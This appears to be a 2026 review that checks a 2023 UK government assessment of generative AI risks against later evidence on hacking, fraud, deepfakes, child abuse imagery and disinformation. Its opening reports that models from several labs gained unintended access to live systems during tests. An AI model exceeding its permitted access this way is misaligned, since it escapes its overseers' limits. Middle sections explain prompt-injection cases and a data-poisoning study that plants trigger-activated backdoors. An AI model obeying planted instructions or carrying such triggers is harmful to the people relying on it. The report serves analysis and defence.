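Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models built by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally gained access to live systems during security tests in summer 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. These incidents come close to weak automation of hacking outside the laboratory, though the models were taking part in tests and no attacker was using them.

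NCSC's own judgement was that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, and that period has not yet ended. The December test makes the judgement look less likely to prove right than it did in May 2025.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

For most of 2026, AI's growing abilities did not produce a matching growth in attacks. NCSC's annual figures show no steady increase. In the year to August 2024, it helped with 430 incidents and rated 89 of them nationally significant. The next year the figures were 429 and 204, and in the year to August 2026, as Constantin reported, they were 337 and 80. These counts depend on what victims report and how NCSC classifies it, so the fall does not prove that Britain was safer, but an AI-driven surge of serious attacks ought to have shown up in them.

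Attackers also continued to rely on familiar methods. In the latest year, they began 88% of incidents at large organisations by phishing, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing application, misusing a valid account, or using a remote access service.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent-based hacking frameworks. Security professionals had designed these frameworks to test their own defences, but attackers were combining them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

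Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the exact number is unknown.

The NCSC had said something different in early November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws but had not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting them. Both statements can be true. If attackers switch to AI tools for attacks they would have made anyway, AI-assisted attacks increase while the total number of attacks stays the same. Reports from victims may also have taken several weeks to reach officials.

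This rise came too late to count towards either deadline, but it closely matches the assessment's expectation that generative AI would increase the speed and scale of existing threats more than it would create new ones. NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing previously out of reach. But the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run.

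They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Evading detection, one of the two areas the drafters called immature in 2023, was apparently still a weakness three years later. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth.

### AI in cyber defence

The assessment was right that AI would also improve digital defences, at least in finding and fixing flaws. The next large demonstration after Big Sleep's discovery in 2024 was a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and produced fixes for 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

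By 2026 software companies were fixing vulnerabilities on a much larger scale. In his November speech, Horne said major companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In one British trial, Project DROMOS, officials used frontier models to examine live government networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

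Finding a flaw helps only the organisations that install the fix. ABC News reported that governments and companies had to update urgently in late October 2026 after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Once the flaws were public, any site that had not updated was exposed. In May 2025 the NCSC had already noted that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in attacks had shrunk to days. It gave only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and considered a divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems almost certain.

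Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at NCSC, gave a more basic reason why defenders might fall behind, in a blog post that Martin described in September 2026. An attacking agent gets a clear signal of success, because it either gains access or does not, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad fix or a faulty firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve defensive actions and answer for them, which slows defenders down.

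The centre was more hopeful in its November review, where it said it believed the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who control their own systems and can change them. The two positions are compatible if Chismon was describing the present and the review the longer term. The centre also made the advantage conditional on investment and careful adoption. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents that will start by detecting and blocking attacks.

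## Did AI systems themselves become a weak point?

AI systems had become a weak point by both deadlines, as the assessment predicted. Researchers found flaws in nearly every kind of product it listed. But the best-documented harm came from people who trusted false answers or gave a chatbot confidential data. Attackers who hijacked AI systems did less harm.

The assessment gives no probability for its claim that generative AI "presents a new attack surface" (more places for an attacker to try), and a single flaw in one product would make the claim true. It is therefore more useful to ask how far each weakness had developed.

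### The five listed weaknesses

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Clearest evidence by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The model learns a hidden behaviour from documents planted in its training data | Laboratory demonstration |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions planted in material it reads | Flaws in products |
| Model inversion | The model reveals data it learned from | Flaw in a product |
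| Perturbation | A small change to an input makes the system misread it | Flaw in a product |
| Attacks on computing power | An attacker takes over the machines that run AI | Harm to real organisations |

The table would look the same for 1 January 2025, although the most important poisoning study came later that year.

Researchers published evidence on model inversion within weeks of the assessment. In November 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities reported that about $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT had produced more than 10,000 passages memorised from its training data. Some passages included people's contact details.

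Perturbation is an older problem that mainly affects image-recognition systems. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab used a few small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla on Autopilot into the wrong lane. This showed that the weakness was real, but the system did not use generative AI, so the case is little evidence about the technology the drafters were assessing.

Attacks on computing power had gone furthest. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had spent about seven months breaking into servers running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. The attackers used some of the servers to mine cryptocurrency. This was fairly ordinary hacking, since they wanted expensive processors and it hardly mattered what the owners used them for.

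### Prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC, describes a recruitment program that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model follows this instruction, the candidate has taken control of the program without having access to it.

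This resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a computer runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

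Filters that look for suspicious phrases do not help much, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. David C recommends limiting what the model can do. When the model reads something from a stranger, it should have only the permissions that its owner would give that stranger. This is sound advice, but it makes assistants less useful. An assistant that reads incoming email is most useful if it can also search its owner's files, and the rule forbids that combination.

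Researchers had found such flaws in widely used products by both deadlines. BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, cites an August 2024 flaw in Slack AI, an assistant in a workplace messaging service, that let attackers extract information by planting messages. A more serious flaw followed in June 2025. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that could have exposed an organisation's data without anyone clicking anything. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

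A clear case of harm to a company came seven weeks after the later deadline. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, someone reportedly used prompt injection against an AI system that sorted bug reports for Cline, which makes a coding agent. This helped the attacker obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An unauthorised version released on 17 February 2026 installed another program on users' computers. Cline described that program as harmless and found no sign that user data had leaked, but the attacker could have installed something worse.

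Attackers had not yet adopted the technique widely. Google searched for known phrases in a public archive that takes in 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI systems away. The few malicious ones were crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a small base. The search left out most social media and would have missed unfamiliar wording, so it probably undercounted the more skilful attempts.

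### How few poisoned documents does it take?

Anyone can publish web pages that may end up in a model's training data. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be harder to poison than small ones because they are trained on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

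Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents of that length were enough. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

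Each model size was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and data three times at each of three levels of poisoning, for 72 models in all.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

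The researchers got similar results in a second set of experiments, in which the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that effect. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then made the model comply, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

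The result removes one reason to think that scale protects a model, but it does not show that anyone could sabotage a leading commercial one. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and the effect would have to survive later training. The version that defeats refusals is more dangerous, but it requires access to data that a company selects much more carefully than web pages.

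### Leaks, false citations and bias

Confidential data can leak without an attacker. In October 2025 the government of New South Wales disclosed that a contractor had uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet containing personal details of up to 3,000 people in a flood-recovery programme. Britain's Upper Tribunal addressed the same problem in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration case decided in November 2025 in which "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. According to Malhotra, of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the tribunal warned lawyers that putting client documents into an open AI tool gives up confidentiality and legal privilege, the client's right to keep legal advice secret.

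AI agents can also find and expose secrets that nobody meant to give them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file, read far more of the computer's stored settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords. The account appears to rest on data from NordLayer, which sells security software, and it came too late for either deadline.

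The evidence on false citations is stronger, because judges check citations and publish what they find. In December 2023, less than two months after the assessment, a British tax tribunal found that a taxpayer had relied on nine invented cases. The leading ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two claims together. In the first, a homeless man's lawyers cited five cases that did not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real judgment on business rates. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, but could not determine whether AI was involved. The barrister denied using AI for research but later accepted that AI summaries in search results might have played a part.

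In the second claim, against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it.

The High Court said that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". It also noted that there was plenty of professional guidance on the problem. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, had issued guidance in January 2024. Lawyers were making a known mistake that warnings alone had not stopped.

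Lee, a barrister who tracks these cases, had counted at least 31 in the UK and about 800 worldwide by December 2025. A few months later, Doughty Street Chambers published his updated UK total of 38. Charlotin, who keeps an international database, had listed 1,352 by April 2026. Both counts include some cases in which AI use was only suspected, and they may have grown partly because judges and opposing lawyers now look for false citations. The totals are very small compared with the more than one million claims that reach the county courts of England and Wales each year, but they include only the errors that someone caught.

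False AI output was also used to support a public decision in Britain. In autumn 2025 the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match at Aston Villa. The police intelligence behind the ban mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. The chief constable told MPs in January 2026 that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot. This closely resembles the "compromised human decision-making" in the assessment, although the police had other grounds for their advice and the ban might have gone ahead without the invented match.

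There is good evidence of bias in AI systems, but less evidence that it has affected decisions. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the real care records of 617 older people, swapped the sex of each person and asked several language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men than for women with identical needs, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker reading Gemma's summaries might therefore give a woman less care. The study, published in 2025, did not test whether this had happened at any council. It does show that bias can depend on the model, so an organisation could check for it before buying one.

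### Dependence on a few suppliers

The assessment warned of supply chains that were opaque, fragile and "controlled by a small number of firms". An outage on 18 November 2025 fitted that description well. A fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites, disrupted much of the web for roughly three hours. ChatGPT and Claude belong to rival companies, but both failed because they relied on Cloudflare, which few users knew. Someone who kept accounts with both as a precaution could have lost access to both at once.

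Outages also provide a way to measure dependence. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times, and found that volume fell significantly during the outages. Some investors had evidently come to rely on the chatbot within a year or two of its release. A temporary dip in trading is much less serious than the "cascading failures" the drafters feared, but it shows that an interruption at one company can affect a market with no formal connection to it.

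By 2025 ministers regarded the problem as permanent. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists the dominance of global technology companies, and the resulting concentration of risk, among 26 long-term risks to the country. It gives no probabilities, on the grounds that they are less useful for persistent risks than for sudden emergencies. That is also a reasonable defence of the assessment's vague wording on suppliers, since dependence builds up gradually and there is no single moment when a prediction of it comes true.

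### Physical risk

The drafters judged it "likely" (55–75%) that physical risk would rise as generative AI entered infrastructure and buildings. This judgement concerns AI inside physical systems, not hackers who use AI to attack them. They thought that AI without adequate controls might fail in new ways or let attackers in.

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated the second possibility in a flat they had set up for the purpose. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation, and this prompt injection got Google's Gemini assistant to switch on a boiler and open the shutters. Google had added protections by the time the researchers published.

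Counting accidents would not settle whether the judgement was right. Neither a clean record nor a single accident would be enough to show whether risk had risen. Risk depends on how many systems use AI, how often each one fails and how much damage a failure does. If the number of systems doubles while the failure rate halves, the total risk stays the same. Even if 1,000 installations ran for a year without an accident, that would be statistically compatible with an annual accident rate of up to about 0.3% each, or three accidents a year across the group.

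The best evidence for the assessment's judgement is that AI systems became more exposed to attack. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the spread of AI through Britain's critical infrastructure "almost certainly" gave attackers more to aim at. It noted that organisations were increasingly connecting AI to operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. Attackers could already use prompt injection, it said, to get from an AI system into wider systems. It also warned that developers racing to release products might neglect security.

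The assessment's judgement was therefore probably correct by the end of 2025, though nobody has measured the risk itself. The NCSC could be more confident partly because it made a narrower claim. An operator can list the pumps and switches an AI system can reach, but cannot easily calculate how much more likely an accident has become.

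## Was it right about fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images?

The assessment was right that criminals would use AI to make more child sexual abuse images, and more realistic ones. It was also right that AI would make some frauds more sophisticated. Fraud became more frequent too, but the statistics don't measure how much of the increase is due to AI. However, the kinds of impersonation that British banks record became much rarer. There is too little data on criminals to tell whether they adopted AI at the same rate as everyone else.

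### What would confirm the judgements?

The UK Government wrote in one sentence that criminals' use of AI would "highly likely accelerate the frequency and sophistication" of eight kinds of crime: fraud, scams, voice cloning, other impersonation, child sexual abuse images, ransomware, and the theft of money and of data. That makes 16 claims, two for each crime, and it is unclear whether "highly likely" (80–90%) applies to each claim or to all of them together. If the claims were independent and each had an 85% chance of coming true, the chance that all 16 would come true would be only about 7%. They are not independent, because the same advance in AI can help with several crimes, but the fairest reading is still that the 80–90% applies to each claim separately.

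"Accelerate" also implies a cause, so the test is whether there was more fraud than there would have been without AI. That is harder to establish than whether fraud rose. Testing it directly would require crime figures that record the use of AI, and some way to tell which of those crimes would have happened anyway. Sophistication is easier to check, because experiments can measure how often fakes fool people and a single case can show what criminals can do. Testing the adoption claim would require comparing the share of criminals who use AI with the share of the public who do, year by year.

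Child sexual abuse images are the simplest of the three to count. The image is itself the crime, so an analyst who recognises it as AI-made also knows what part AI played, whereas a bank transfer doesn't show whether a fraudster used AI.

### Fraud since 2022

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for banks, has the most detailed British figures. It counts every card or account on which fraud caused a loss. Fraud is unauthorised when the criminal makes the payment, usually with stolen card details, and authorised when the criminal tricks the account holder into making it. The US figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and cover all internet crime that victims reported to the bureau. Fraud made up about 85% of the reported losses in 2025.

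| Year | All UK cases | All UK losses | UK authorised cases | UK authorised losses | US losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.99m | £1,212m | 207,372 | £485m | $10.3bn |
| 2023 | 2.97m | £1,168m | 232,427 | £460m | $12.5bn |
| 2024 | 3.68m | £1,228m | 231,474 | £484m | $16.6bn |
| 2025 | 4.06m | £1,280m | 248,070 | £576m | $20.9bn |

British fraud cases rose by 36% between 2022 and 2025, but losses rose by only 6%, which is less than inflation. About nine-tenths of the extra cases were purchases with stolen card details, for an average of £132 each in 2025. UK Finance says criminals commonly get past security checks by tricking people into revealing one-time passcodes. AI might help them write the messages, but the data don't show whether it did.

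Authorised fraud is a better place to look for the effects of AI because it depends on persuasion. Losses in 2024 were almost the same as in 2022, so there was little sign of an AI effect by 1 January 2025, but they rose by 19% in 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that these losses rose by a further 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while the number of unauthorised fraud cases fell by 17%.

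The Crime Survey for England and Wales includes unreported frauds and those in which the victim lost no money. It estimated about 3.5 million incidents in the year to March 2023. According to the Office for National Statistics, the estimate was 3.2 million a year later, then rose 31% to 4.2 million in the year to March 2025. It reached 4.5 million in the year to June 2026. There is no estimate for the year to March 2022 because the pandemic had stopped face-to-face interviews. Interviewers ask about the previous 12 months, so the March 2025 figure includes some incidents from as early as spring 2023. That figure is the best evidence that fraud against individuals was already rising around the earlier deadline.

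### Why the totals do not settle it

None of these British statistics record whether the criminal used AI, so a rise could have other causes, and a fall could have been larger without AI.

The difference between the two countries shows how much causes other than AI matter. Criminals had access to much the same AI tools in both, but recorded losses doubled in the United States between 2022 and 2025 and hardly changed in Britain. This is partly because the two datasets cover different things. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of US losses in 2025, while the British figures cover cards, cheques and bank payments. British banks have also had to refund most victims of authorised fraud since October 2024, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments.

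The British figures for particular scams are more revealing. This table shows the number of cases.

| Scam | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating police or bank staff | 16,948 | 10,594 | 7,789 | 6,016 |
| Impersonating other organisations | 28,419 | 23,562 | 19,770 | 18,435 |
| Impersonating the victim's boss ("CEO fraud") | 432 | 411 | 277 | 197 |
| Investment | 10,085 | 10,226 | 11,809 | 14,893 |
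| Romance | 3,649 | 4,160 | 5,210 | 6,335 |

Cases of criminals impersonating police and bank staff fell by almost two-thirds in three years, and CEO fraud fell by more than half, which suggests that cloned voices did not become a major cause of fraud in Britain. UK Finance credits publicity campaigns and warnings that customers see before they pay. AI may have made the fall smaller than it would otherwise have been, so the judgement could still be right about AI's effect on fraud. But it misled anyone who read it in 2023 as a forecast that banks would see more of these cases.

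Investment and romance scams did increase, and language models are well suited to them because the criminal has to keep up long conversations with many people. These scams can also involve impersonation, such as a fake celebrity endorsement, that banks record under another category. However, the timing of the increase is uncertain. Victims can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases banks confirmed in 2025 had started earlier.

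Many organisations blame AI for the increase anyway. The consumer group Which? (2026) said the growth in authorised payments, particularly international ones and those within the same bank, showed how sophisticated AI-driven scams are. But international payments fall outside the refund rules, so banks have less reason to stop them, and criminals might have moved to them without any help from AI. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology, wrote in their foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use AI to personalise and automate their attacks, but they gave no count of cases involving AI.

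Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) gives a similar example from Cifas, which runs a national fraud database. Cifas warned of growing concern about AI-enabled impersonation and invented identities, but filings for false identities had fallen by 35% in a year. That may be because more fakes are getting past the checks or because there are fewer of them. Firms that gave feedback to Open Banking (2026), which oversees Britain's system for sharing bank data, thought fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not changing fundamentally.

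### The FBI's count of AI-related complaints

The FBI began recording AI-related complaints as a category in 2025. It received 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses, but the share varied widely between types of crime.

| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632m | $8,649m | 7.3% |
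| Romance and similar scams | $19m | $929m | 2.0% |
| Fake or hacked business emails | $30m | $3,047m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19m | $2,135m | 0.9% |
| Impersonating the government | $7m | $798m | 0.9% |

These figures are probably too low, because they depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. Someone who receives a well-written message cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. The figures may also include some scams that did not use AI, because the category covers complaints with "AI-related information", which could include a scam that sold shares in a fictitious AI company.

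The count covers only one year, so it cannot show a trend, but it does give a sense of scale. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if none of the 2024 losses involved AI, the $893 million in AI-related losses recorded for 2025 would explain only about a fifth of that increase. For AI to explain all of it, the true figure would have to be almost five times as high.

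The claim that AI made fraud more frequent was probably correct by the end of 2025. Thousands of victims had reported AI-related crimes, and AI saves so much labour that it is hard to believe criminals would have committed all of them without it. The size of the effect is unknown. The evidence is too weak to judge whether the claim was already correct on 1 January 2025.

### Voice cloning and the Arup video call

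Fraudsters had cloned voices before the assessment. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his German boss. By 2023 the software had become cheap and easy to use, and it needed only a short recording of the voice being cloned.

The best-documented deepfake fraud took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee who handled payments received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but stopped worrying after a video call on which the financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded real. The fraudsters had arranged the call and faked everyone else on it. The employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million),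 and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

Hong Kong police announced the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The police believed the fraudsters had downloaded existing videos of the staff and used AI to add false voices. The fakes asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the call abruptly, without any real conversation. The fraudsters sent further orders by text message.

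Arup said that nobody had broken into its computer systems. Apart from the video, this was an ordinary CEO fraud, and the employee had at first recognised it as one. The AI-generated video overcame those doubts, which makes the case a clear example of what the assessment meant by greater sophistication. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software, which took about 45 minutes.

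One such fraud can take more money than hundreds of ordinary ones combined. Arup lost about £20 million, more than three times the £5.6 million that UK Finance recorded for all CEO fraud in Britain in 2025. The transfers took place in Hong Kong, so they do not appear in the British figures.

Simple checks can still defeat a good fake. In July 2024 a manager at Ferrari took a call from someone who imitated the chief executive's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The manager asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

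People are not good at detecting cloned voices. In an experiment published in 2025 by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, listeners who heard a real voice and its AI clone thought both came from the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a worried parent on a bad phone line would probably do worse.

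Recorded losses from voice cloning are nevertheless small. In the AI section of its report, the FBI put losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million in 2025. It also described job applicants who disguised their voices in online interviews, sometimes with lip movements that did not match the sound. They usually wanted access to a company's network, so the direct losses understate the harm.

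The judgement on sophistication was correct by both deadlines, because the Arup fraud and the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues both date from 2024. But most fraud did not obviously become more effective. The average loss in a British case of authorised fraud was about £2,340 in 2022 and £2,320 in 2025. The average loss in investment scams rose by almost a third, from about £11,300 to £14,900, although AI is not the only possible cause.

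### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, published its first study of AI-made images in the same week as the assessment. The study found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI images in a month. The charity's analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,562 realistic enough for the law to treat them as photographs.

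The charity's analysts judge by eye whether each item is AI-generated, looking for visual errors and using context, such as a forum thread for AI images or a label added by the maker. This method is becoming less reliable as the technology improves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says many of the images now look indistinguishable from photographs, so the analysts probably miss some.

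| Realistic AI material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained it | 193 | 491 |
| Criminal images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images only | About 7,000 | About 4,600 |

A report can be a single web page containing one image or thousands. Using a slightly broader definition, the charity counted 51 reports with AI material in 2023 and 245 in 2024, so the increase was clear by 1 January 2025.

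The number of still images apparently fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to several thousand. Analysts at the charity believe offenders moved to video after developers released several open-weight video models that year. The totals depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports to them, so they do not measure how much material exists. A single large collection can change a year's figure.

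Within a year, offenders also went from making short, simple clips to making longer films with several scenes and, in the most recent ones, AI-generated speech. About 65% of the AI videos fell into the most serious legal category, and AI material in general was more likely than other material to fall into it. The charity also found chatbot services that offered sexual conversations with simulated children, which members of the public had reached through advertisements on mainstream social media.

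AI material is still a tiny share of confirmed reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) put all confirmed reports at 312,030 in 2025, up from 291,730 the year before. Reports with realistic AI material made up about 0.16% of the 2025 total and less than 2% of the increase. The harm is still not minor, because offenders often base the images on real children, including past victims of abuse.

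The judgement was correct on both frequency and sophistication by either deadline. The rise in frequency was easy to predict because realistic AI images of child sexual abuse had barely existed before 2022. The growth of video was less predictable, and the assessment did not mention it.

### Changes in British law

Realistic AI images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain, so prosecutors did not have to wait for new legislation. In 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. A 2009 law covers drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look real. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included using software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images and selling them.

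It was not an offence to own or share an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images, as long as the person had no such images. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to make this a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. It would also extend an existing ban on written guides to child abuse to cover advice on using AI. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of 2025, so neither change was in force by either deadline.

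In November 2025 ministers introduced an amendment that would let authorised testers legally check whether an AI model can produce child sexual abuse images. Without it, testing is a crime because it involves trying to make such an image. The Internet Watch Foundation wants companies to be required to test their models before release, but the amendment would not do this. In December the government also announced a ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs.

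Abuse images cross borders easily, and those made with AI are not illegal in every EU country. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the gaps in the law made its first large investigation of such images exceptionally difficult. Police in 19 countries took part, and by February 2025 they had arrested 25 people connected with a website where a Danish man distributed images he had made with AI.

### How fast did criminals adopt AI?

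The assessment judged it "highly likely" that criminals would adopt generative AI "at the same rate and pace as the general population", with some early adopters. It is safer to read this as meaning that criminals would be neither far ahead of the public nor far behind. Taken literally, it is a bold prediction, because criminals could adopt the technology faster or more slowly than the public.

Surveys give a good picture of how much the public uses generative AI. Deloitte found that the share of people in Britain aged 16 to 75 who had ever used it rose from 26% in 2023 to 36% in 2024. In a Reuters Institute survey of six countries including Britain, the share who used it weekly rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

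Nobody has comparable figures for criminals. In its March 2025 assessment of organised crime, Europol described gangs that used AI to write to victims in several languages and to impersonate people, but it did not estimate how many did so. The FBI's 2.2% cannot provide that figure because it is a share of complaints, and a fraudster might use a chatbot every day to translate messages without any victim finding out.

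The partial evidence suggests that some groups adopted generative AI faster than others. People who make child sexual abuse images were early adopters, and according to the Internet Watch Foundation they began using the new video models of 2025 as soon as they came out. Hackers seem to have been slower. The security company Sophos studied discussions on criminal forums in late 2023 and found many users sceptical of language models. When it looked again in January 2025, attitudes had changed only a little. Forum users may not be typical of hackers, and are even less likely to be typical of fraudsters.

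The judgement on adoption is plausible but cannot be confirmed or ruled out for either deadline. Police could have made it testable by recording each year what share of the phones and computers they seized in fraud cases contained evidence of AI use, and comparing that with surveys of AI use among the public.

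## Was it right about disinformation and public trust?

People used AI to make political content in most of the countries that held national elections in 2024, but researchers found no conclusive evidence that it changed a result. The assessment was right that AI could make disinformation more plentiful and persuasive, and that synthetic media could become a large share of online content. Its judgement that political risks would become "as significant as digital risks" by the end of 2025 was probably wrong. Trust in British governments was very low, but most of the fall came before the assessment.

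### Tests for the claims

Only one of the assessment's judgements about politics uses a term from the probability yardstick. The assessment rated it "likely" (55–75%) that political activists and lone actors would use generative AI for their own ends, and this had happened by both deadlines. In January 2024 a political consultant hired a New Orleans street magician to fake President Joe Biden's voice for a recorded phone call that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician said the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

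The other claims give neither a probability nor a way to measure the outcome, so each needs a test.

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political risks become "as significant as digital risks" to 2025 | Political harm on the scale of AI-assisted fraud, hacking and abuse images | Much less political harm, even though researchers looked for it |
| AI "can be used to increase the scale, persuasiveness and frequency" of disinformation | Real cases, and experiments in which AI persuades better than older methods | AI content that costs as much as other content and persuades no better |
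| Synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion" of online content by 2026 | A quarter or more of a broad sample | A few per cent |
| Synthetic media "risks eroding public trust in government" | A fall in trust after AI content spread, especially among people who saw it | Steady trust, or a fall with other causes |
| Watermarks are "currently unreliable" and will need updating | Tools that still miss much AI content | A tool that recognises most AI content even after ordinary editing |

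The UK Government also ranked digital risks first "to 2025", so the first claim can be true only if political risks caught up near the end of the period. The fairest date to test that claim is therefore 31 December 2025.

### Counting AI content in the 2024 elections

Most researchers studied the 2024 elections by collecting cases of generative AI use. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, did the widest search. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It lists 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties were behind 25% of the incidents and foreign actors behind 20%, while almost half had no known source.

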